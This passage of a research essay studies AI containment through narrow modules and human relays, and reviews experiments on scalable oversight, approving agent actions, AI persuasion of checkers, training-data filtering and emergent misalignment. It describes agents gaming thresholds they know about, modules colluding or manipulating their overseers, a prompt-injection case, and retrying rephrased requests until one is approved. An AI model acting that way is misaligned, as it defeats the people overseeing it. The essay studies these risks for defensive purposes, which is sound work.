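Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any threshold they know about, so they recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. Gradual growth is harder to detect because there may be no sudden jump, so they also suggest watching long-term trends. A better orchestrator could also push a group of agents over a threshold, since it is meant to make the group suddenly more capable. A company that had just bought one would then have a reason to ask for a higher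 threshold.

### How a human relay would run

A human relay is the strictest of these restrictions short of isolating the modules completely. The person who checks payments at the outer boundary sees only what leaves the group, but in a relay people also read everything the modules send one another.

Suppose the four agents in the financial example had to work this way. Agent A's request for a company's filings goes into a queue. A human reader sees the text, the sender, the recipient and the task a person originally set. She can pass the request on, refuse it or return it with a question. She can also rewrite it in her own words, which takes longer but removes anything that depends on the exact wording. Agent B receives only what she sends, and its reply goes through the same process.

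The relay would record each message as the module wrote it, the version the reader delivered, who made the decision and when, and the reason for any refusal. A run of refusals involving one module would be a good reason to examine it.

The people reading the messages would need a standard for refusing them. The simplest is to refuse any message that the task does not require. Agent A needs the company's filings to write its report, but not the directors' home addresses. This standard would catch a module that strayed from its task, but it would be less effective against a harmful plan in which each message also had a legitimate purpose.

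The analysis needs about six messages, because Agent A sends a request to each of the other three and receives three replies. If each message waited five minutes for approval, the relay would add half an hour, which most customers could probably accept. The attachments would be a bigger problem, since a 60,000-word filing would take four hours to read at 250 words a minute. It might be better for the reader to download the filing from the regulator herself and give it to Agent C, because she would then know that no module had altered it.

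A relay could also make it harder for modules to work together against people. Drexler's article *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists free communication between any pair of systems among the conditions that favour collusion, and constrained communication among those that disrupt it. But a module that is secretly general and dangerous may not need help, and a rule about messages between modules will not restrain it.

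### How many readers a relay needs

Ten modules make 45 pairs. If each pair exchanges 20 messages an hour and each message is 200 words long, the modules produce 180,000 words an hour. One person reading non-stop at 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words an hour, so passing every message through people would take 12 of them.

Doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and therefore the work. With an orchestrator, the work grows much more slowly because the other modules exchange messages only with the orchestrator. The table assumes the same traffic on every channel, counts the orchestrator as one of the modules and rounds up to whole readers.

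| Modules | Pairs | Readers if every pair communicates | Readers if all messages go to or from one orchestrator |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 12 | 3 |
| 20 | 190 | 51 | 6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 327 | 14 |

These figures are optimistic because they allow no time for thought. At 250 words a minute, a reader spends 48 seconds reading each message. If she also took two minutes to decide what to do with it, ten modules would need 42 readers instead of 12. Even without that extra time, keeping 12 readers on duty day and night would take about 50 employees working 40 hours a week.

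They also assume that modules write at a pace that suits people. Software can produce 200 words in seconds, so the relay would have to limit how many messages each module could send. Fixed interfaces would help, because a person can check a company name and two figures much faster than a page of prose.

In the first version of their paper, Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may act too fast for human checks to be feasible if the system is to remain competitive. They also warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people doing the checking. Researchers have begun to measure this risk in experiments on persuasion and oversight. With a strict relay, overload at least doesn't let unread messages through, because they stay in the queue until someone reads them. The pressure then falls on the readers, whose managers can see the queue growing.

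### People as parts of the combined system

A human relay can fail even if everyone follows the rules. If 12 people split the messages, each reads about a twelfth of them. Like a filter that checks one output at a time, they could approve every part of a plan without any of them recognising the plan. The modules would then have combined through the people relaying their messages.

In the first version of their paper, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that a patchwork AGI might include people who performed narrow tasks, "perhaps ignorant of the wider context". These people could supply what software lacks, such as legal standing, a body or the trust of other people.

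In the revised paper, Tomašev and colleagues argue that whether a group of agents and people counts as a patchwork AGI depends on how much the people do and who is in charge. If the agents choose the objectives and coordinate the work, and people only carry out small specialised jobs, the group is still a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They are responding to the objection that the label may seem trivial, since any group that includes people can do whatever those people can do.

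By this standard, the 12 readers are supervisors if people set the task and the readers know enough about it to recognise when a message doesn't belong, but they are closer to components if an AI sets the task and each reader only checks that a message looks harmless.

Some software already lets agents call on people. *A2H* (2026) describes a protocol in which each person has a "Human Card" listing their identity, role, capabilities, availability and preferred contact method. An agent can use these cards to find an approver or an expert and send them a request. This seems a sensible way to get a decision from the right person, and a relay would need a similar directory. But the relay should assign the readers, since a module that could choose its own reader would have some influence over the verdict.

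One remedy is to assign readers by task, so that a single person follows the financial analysis from the first request to the final report. If each message were 200 words long, she could read at most 75 an hour, so no project could produce more than that. This would limit the size of the modules' joint projects as well as their speed. Another remedy is to have an AI summarise all the messages for a supervisor, which allows larger projects but makes the supervisor dependent on the summary.

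### Coordination without messages

Systems can coordinate without sending one another messages. Ants do this when they follow scent trails that other ants have left. Tomašev and colleagues mention pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Modules that share a database could affect one another in a similar way, because each would see the others' changes.

Identical modules may not need a shared environment to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents can be copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to pursue the same goals. Copies kept apart will often make the same choice in the same situation. If that choice is harmful, passing their messages through people won't prevent it, because the copies don't need to communicate to make it.

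A relay could treat shared storage as a channel by giving each module its own copy of the data and having a reader approve any change before it reached the other copies. This would stop modules from passing unread messages through storage, but people would have more to read. This approach would not work for the outside world, since two modules that trade the same shares will see each other's effect on the price whatever the readers do.

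Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommended looking for correlated outcomes and simultaneous changes as well as reading message logs. Such patterns are often innocent. If two modules that manage different shops both order umbrellas on the same morning, both probably used the weather forecast. A correlation would give people a reason to investigate, but they would need to know what information each module had before calling it coordination.

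### When the orchestrator becomes the general system

The table shows that with 20 modules, an orchestrator reduces the number of readers from 51 to six, which is why anyone running a relay would want one. But every result then passes through that one module, which also decides what to ask next and could become the general system that separation was meant to prevent.

Hyland and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several limited orchestrators, publishing their rules for routing tasks, and having the orchestrators check one another. Decisions that matter for safety would go to people or to certified systems. Narrow mandates and published rules seem practical for routine work. A rule such as "send company filings to Agent C" fits in a few lines of ordinary code, which anyone can inspect and which has no intelligence of its own.

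Unfamiliar tasks are harder because someone has to work out how to divide the job, which modules to use and whether the results fit together. This takes broad understanding, so an orchestrator that does it well will tend to be general. Cross-checking also conflicts with keeping each orchestrator's view narrow, because an orchestrator that sees little of a project cannot tell whether another has planned it badly.

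Removing the orchestrator would not be enough where agents can talk freely. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might form without one, as agents borrow one another's skills or buy them in a market. A relay at least slows that process and lets people see it, so its orchestrator deserves the closest attention.

People could coordinate the modules themselves. An analyst could divide the financial report into parts, send each part to a module and assemble the results. Because she would know the purpose of every message, this would also solve much of the problem of readers who see only fragments. But the modules could then work together only on projects that a person could plan. This would still allow a great deal of useful work, while excluding discoveries that depend on combining ideas in ways no person would think of.

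Whoever runs the gateways or the relay would also have considerable power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They want several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene. To oversee a relay, each body would need access to the messages and enough staff to read them.

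## Experiments on weaker overseers and human checkers

Any plan to control a stronger AI depends on a weaker party noticing when something is wrong. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, because the supervision has to keep working as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisor. They study it by having weak language models supervise stronger ones, and by asking people to review work that an AI does better than they do. A person who approves messages between modules would be doing that kind of review all day.

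### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop a misbehaving opponent. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict each one's chance of winning. An overseer rated G has a 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)) chance of beating an opponent rated H. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind should win one game in 11.

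Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, since a model may be better at catching tricks than at playing them. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The comparison shows how much greater general ability helps in each role.

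Oversight could cross a large gap in ability in several smaller steps. A trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted checker of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of four stages works 80% of the time, all four work only 41% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability, and the chance of success with that number.

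| Game | Who benefited from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Judging a debate | The judge, while the debaters stayed about level | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden culprit in a group | Both sides, but the group more | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in a program | Mostly the model hiding the flaw | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a role-played story | The overseer, while the escaping model stayed about level | 9.4% |

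The debate figure of 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The escape game has the lowest estimate, even though only the overseer improved with ability. These results are compatible, because an overseer that benefits a lot from ability also does much worse without it.

These estimates are extrapolated from fitted lines, because the models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 and no two were 400 points apart. In the program game, even the strongest flaw-writers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest checkers, whereas the estimate implies 90% for a larger gap. Stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

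The study's specific failure rates are therefore less reliable than its broader findings that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows and that results vary greatly by task. The study also had no human overseers, and its models date from early 2025.

### Help from a critic

One way to help a weak judge is to give it a strong critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher on a combined measure of accuracy than when it heard only from the proposer. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

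The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing, which would matter to a relay with a long queue.

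Debate also helps people, though not by enough to make them reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one copy argued for a single answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Groups of judges whose votes had different weights did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

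The starting figures were low partly because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Even so, people who had read a debate were wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. These results look less favourable than those of Elasky and colleagues. One likely reason is that Carro and colleagues told each debater which side to take, so one debater always defended a falsehood as well as it could, whereas the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study gave their own opinions. A module trying to mislead people would behave more like the debater defending the falsehood.

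A relay reader who sees one message from one module is in the same position as the people who heard a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. So it would make sense for a relay to pair important messages with an objection from a different module, even though this gives the reader more to read.

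### Approving one action at a time

The harm is often not visible in the message itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

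Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
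| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest displays. These results support assigning a relay's readers by task, since a reader who gets a random share of the messages lacks the history that helped these volunteers most.

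Even the best of these rates would be a problem in a relay, because a module can rephrase a refused request and try again. If every attempt had an independent 24.2% chance of approval, at least one of three attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Requiring approval from two readers would cut the chance for a single attempt to about 6% if their mistakes were unrelated, but people often miss the same things.

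The relay with ten modules in the earlier example carries 900 messages an hour. Readers who refused 14% of legitimate messages would also wrongly stop nearly 130 an hour, and managers would soon want them to be more lenient. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were bad, but a relay reader might see only one bad request in several thousand and would find it much harder to stay alert.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether it is better to decide in advance what an agent may do. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI agent, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people had to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending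 money or deleting things.

The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring a person to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they mostly said yes when asked. The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Of these, 148 (about 60%) went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. The 20.1-point gap implies that people who had to approve every action still let through roughly 40%.

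Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since people can welcome something they did not ask for. But the approvals suggest that asking a person is a weak safeguard when the person has no firm reason to refuse. A rule that blocks a message automatically, such as a fixed format with no field for the directors' home addresses, doesn't depend on the reader's willingness to refuse.

### Checking a system that is usually right

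A reviewer who trusts the AI is likely to repeat its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question a language model at length, and they knew it was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by simply accepting its answers.

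A person who always agrees with the AI adds nothing to safety, because she also approves its mistakes. Some participants caught mistakes, usually by questioning the model until it contradicted itself. Seeing arguments for both answers beforehand also made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which contradicted themselves more readily than current models do, so questioning them this way may now be less effective.

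Expertise only partly protects human checkers from an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A relay reader who has approved a module's messages for months without trouble could easily be in the same situation.

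Other studies found much less harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 hard questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not significantly change it where the AI was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who fail to respond. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost by following its bad advice.

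Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Someone checking a legal requirement can compare the AI's conclusion with a definite standard, while someone with no medical training has little to rely on besides the AI's explanation. A relay would be more reliable if its readers had sources that no module controlled and were asked questions with definite answers, such as "Do these figures match the company's filing?" rather than "Does this message seem safe?"

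All these averages also count every mistake equally. A relay is meant to catch rare, deliberate deception, and a reader could get worse at that while improving on average. Help that raises overall accuracy is still useful in a court office, where most errors are honest and people can appeal.

### Whether an AI could talk the reader round

The module might persuade a reader to approve a message even if she recognises that it is questionable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

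AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online participants did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

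The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. People were also very poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

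For a relay, this means that short messages and enforced delays should remove much of a module's advantage, although it might still argue as well as the best human debaters. Formats that leave no room for argument would be safer. A reader's impression of the module's honesty is very unreliable, so somebody has to check the claims separately.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

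The covert campaign shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is compatible with no effect. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader attitude scale, the covert campaign had a statistically significant effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But people who did encounter it changed their views only slightly, probably because a brief remark is less convincing than a sustained argument. Timing may also have contributed, since Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately and persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Yet even among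 people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to raise the subject in the last day, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

The two studies agree that AI is very persuasive in sustained conversation. They differ on how dangerous this is, because most people rarely have such conversations about politics. A relay reader is less protected than most people because her job is to read the modules' messages, so she can't change the subject or switch to another chatbot. She also decides within minutes, long before the effect fades. One forceful argument for approving a particular message therefore seems a bigger threat to her than passing remarks spread over a long period.

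This is a problem for relays that let readers send questions back. Asking questions helped participants in Recchia and colleagues' study find errors, but it also starts the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive. A reader could instead ask a different module, or one person could ask the questions while another, who sees only the checked facts, makes the decision.

It is somewhat reassuring that people partly noticed the covert campaign. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though the differences were small. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it. A relay that keeps every message would make such audits easy.

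### From these models to a superintelligence

No system in these experiments was superintelligent, and most were weaker than today's best models. The overseers' failures are therefore more informative about the future than their successes. If people approve a quarter of the unsafe requests that researchers wrote in advance, a cleverer system could do at least as well by sending similar ones. Their refusal of the other three quarters is little evidence of how they would respond to a system that studies a particular reader and chooses its requests accordingly. None of the requests in the approval experiments came from a system trying to get past the person deciding.

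But a failure also reflects how the checking was set up. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better displays more than halved unsafe approvals. Nobody has yet measured how well trained readers do when they specialise in one task, use independent sources and answer narrow questions.

The rating method of Engels and colleagues is also limited because Chatbot Arena scores come from people's votes. If two systems are both far smarter than the voters, the voters may be unable to tell which is smarter, so the scores could stop measuring ability for the systems where it matters most.

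Their model suggests that future experiments should look for a plateau, a point beyond which extra intelligence no longer helps. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. Engels and colleagues observed a plateau in a simple counting game once the models had found the best strategy. A superintelligence may have no advantage over an ordinary program when a reader only has to confirm a company's name and two figures against a public filing, but its advantage could keep growing when she has to judge whether a new research plan is wise. In the debate and escape games, the overseen models gained little from being smarter, but their range of ability was too narrow to show whether they had reached a plateau or would have improved again with more ability.

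## Experiments on keeping models narrow and on combining them

Modules would be easier for humans to check if each knew nothing outside its own subject and if they gained little by working together. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly for other reasons. Those who leave subjects out of a model's training usually want to prevent misuse, and those who compare single agents with teams usually want better results.

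### Leaving a subject out of training

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to leave text about that subject out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed terms such as "pathogen" and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspect documents from the last phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. They then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

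The models trained on filtered text did about as well as random guessing on the dangerous biology when they had to rate possible answers one at a time. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words).

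Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text, since a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. It can also miss short passages in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers removed medical content instead and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

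Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. An unfiltered model could have learned to predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model would have needed about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

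Both experiments removed one subject from a general model, whereas making a narrow module would require removing everything except one subject. Filtering may also work less well for abilities than for facts. Facts about viruses appear in recognisable passages, but examples of planning and persuasion appear throughout novels, emails and business reports, so there may be no distinct body of text to remove.

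A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. This is a serious limitation for Drexler's 2015 proposal, in which a specialist is safe because it lacks certain facts, since another module could supply them in a message. Filtering therefore makes rules about communication more important. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this ability by letting only trusted users connect a model to a database of sensitive facts. The readers in a human relay could control access in the same way.

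### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model. Unlearning modifies an existing model and is much cheaper, but O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo the effects of current unlearning methods with at most a few hundred steps of retraining.

Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, worked about as well as filtering until the models were trained further. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no focus on biology, quickly made it ineffective. The models could not have relearned the dangerous material from that text, so they must still have contained most of it.

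One advantage of circuit breaking was that it stopped models from using dangerous passages included in their prompts. Combining it with filtering protected models better than either method alone. But no combination worked when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained a model and gave it the relevant passage.

These experiments roughly apply Armstrong's distance test, which measures how much a module would have to change to gain other abilities. By this test, a filtered model is much further from the forbidden ability than a model that has unlearned it. But the measured distance is only an upper limit, because a better training method might need fewer steps.

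### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model, which means giving it extra training on one kind of task. This narrow training can have much broader effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also started giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or recommending illegal acts. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same kind of fine-tuning.

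Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained a model on secure code, so specialising in programming was not the cause. Nor did it appear when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalised from the apparent intent behind the code, as if it had learned to be an assistant that secretly harms its users.

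Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Beforehand, they measured how similar the original model's internal response to each of 822 test questions was to its response to the training examples. The closer a question was to the training examples by this measure, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the effect on average even though the content stayed the same.

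If Li and colleagues are right, testers can predict where a badly trained specialist model is most likely to misbehave, and should begin with questions that resemble its training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is more brittle than early reports implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign models, realign them and misalign them again.

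Researchers have found it hard to keep the damage within one domain. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere. Correcting the model afterwards worked only partly in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, and adjusting its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Changing the order of the original training may be more promising. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model that learned one task before another stored them in separable circuits, which let researchers train it more precisely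 to refuse one of them.

A module made by fine-tuning a general model is still a general model, and mistakes in its training can change its behavior on subjects it was never meant to handle. Users may never see the change if the module answers only programming questions, but they would if someone later gave it a wider job. Developers should therefore test a module outside its domain even if they do not plan to use it there.

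Checking the training data is not always enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A relay reader would have had no reason to object to those sequences. But the influence passed through training, so modules that never learn from the messages they receive, as in Drexler's design, would not be influenced in this way.

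### When a team beats one agent

Researchers can measure what combining systems adds only if they give the single agent and the team the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two on six kinds of task using 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions, and matched total computing. Agents in a team either worked independently, reported to an orchestrator, discussed the task as equals, or combined the last two. The table shows how the worst and best type of team compared with a single agent on each task. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as +25%.

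| Task | Single agent's average score | Worst type of team | Best type of team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

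Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the change was −0.3%. The large gain in finance and the large loss in planning are both explained by how well the task divides into parts. An analyst's report divides well, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, putting the blocks in place and crafting the wall, in that order. When a team split the job, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the supplies, although every agent could already see the supplies. The messages between them used computing that a single agent could have spent on the task.

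Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Today's models succeed well above that rate on many tasks, so they may gain less from such teams. Developers can still use teams for much harder problems. For example, OpenAI used many agents for its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

Success on that scale does not show how much the agents gained from talking to one another, because a large team also uses far more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to separate the effect of discussion from that of extra computing. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. In one of the studies, across 14 combinations of model and test, a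 single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a simple vote among five separate attempts, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for questions that require several linked facts. With the same amount of reasoning, one agent did at least as well as a team. The paper predicts that teams will become competitive when a single agent has trouble using all the material it is given.

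Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason for these results. Messages between agents can add information only if the agents have different evidence, although the extra thinking may still help when their evidence is the same. For example, suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two of them can do no better than guess, because a coin they haven't seen could change the answer, but all three together can always get it right.

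Most of the experiments in which teams gained little used agents with access to the same information. Modules that each know only one subject are more like the three people with coins, so they could gain much more from communicating, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep them apart for safety. It is less certain that they would gain more in practice. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-choice question among agents and let them debate, they did worse than random guessing.

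### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. The first figure measures how much extra work coordination failures caused, estimated from records of the runs. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

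An orchestrator can catch some mistakes before they reach the final answer, and a human reader in a relay might do the same. But the experiment doesn't show that this was why orchestrated teams did better. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, their measure of error spread no longer helped predict success.

In the app-building tasks studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens when the team had about eight members. In larger teams, the extra tokens used for coordination increasingly outweighed the savings from sharing the work. This result is only about token use, so it does not rule out that larger teams could do more.

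### Better at a task or more general

A combined system can outperform each of its parts without becoming more general. Suppose one module translates Japanese and another answers chemistry questions. Together they can explain a Japanese chemistry paper, which neither could do alone, but they still cannot write a contract or plan a journey. Combining them adds an ability that draws on both domains, but it doesn't help with most other tasks.

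In Kim and colleagues' results, too, the gain in one field did not carry over to others. The same team arrangements that greatly improved performance at financial analysis did badly at planning. A patchwork AGI would need gains across many fields.

The experiments also started with general-purpose models. Each agent in the finance team could have attempted any of the other agents' jobs, so even if the team had proved broadly capable, that would not have shown that narrow models can combine into a general system. A better experiment would train several models, each on data filtered to a single domain, then connect them and test the group on tasks from many fields. Researchers could compare the group's scores with those of its best member and an ordinary general model. They could also vary how freely the models communicated, to find out how much a human relaying their messages would limit what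 the group could do.

The closest result is probably from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that models without knowledge of a subject could answer questions about it after reading a passage. But the researchers supplied the passage, and it contained the answer to each question. A team of modules would have to work out what information it was missing, find the module that had it and use the reply correctly. Agents performed poorly in the experiment that divided evidence among them, which suggests that this can be difficult, at least for the open-weight model used there.

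### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

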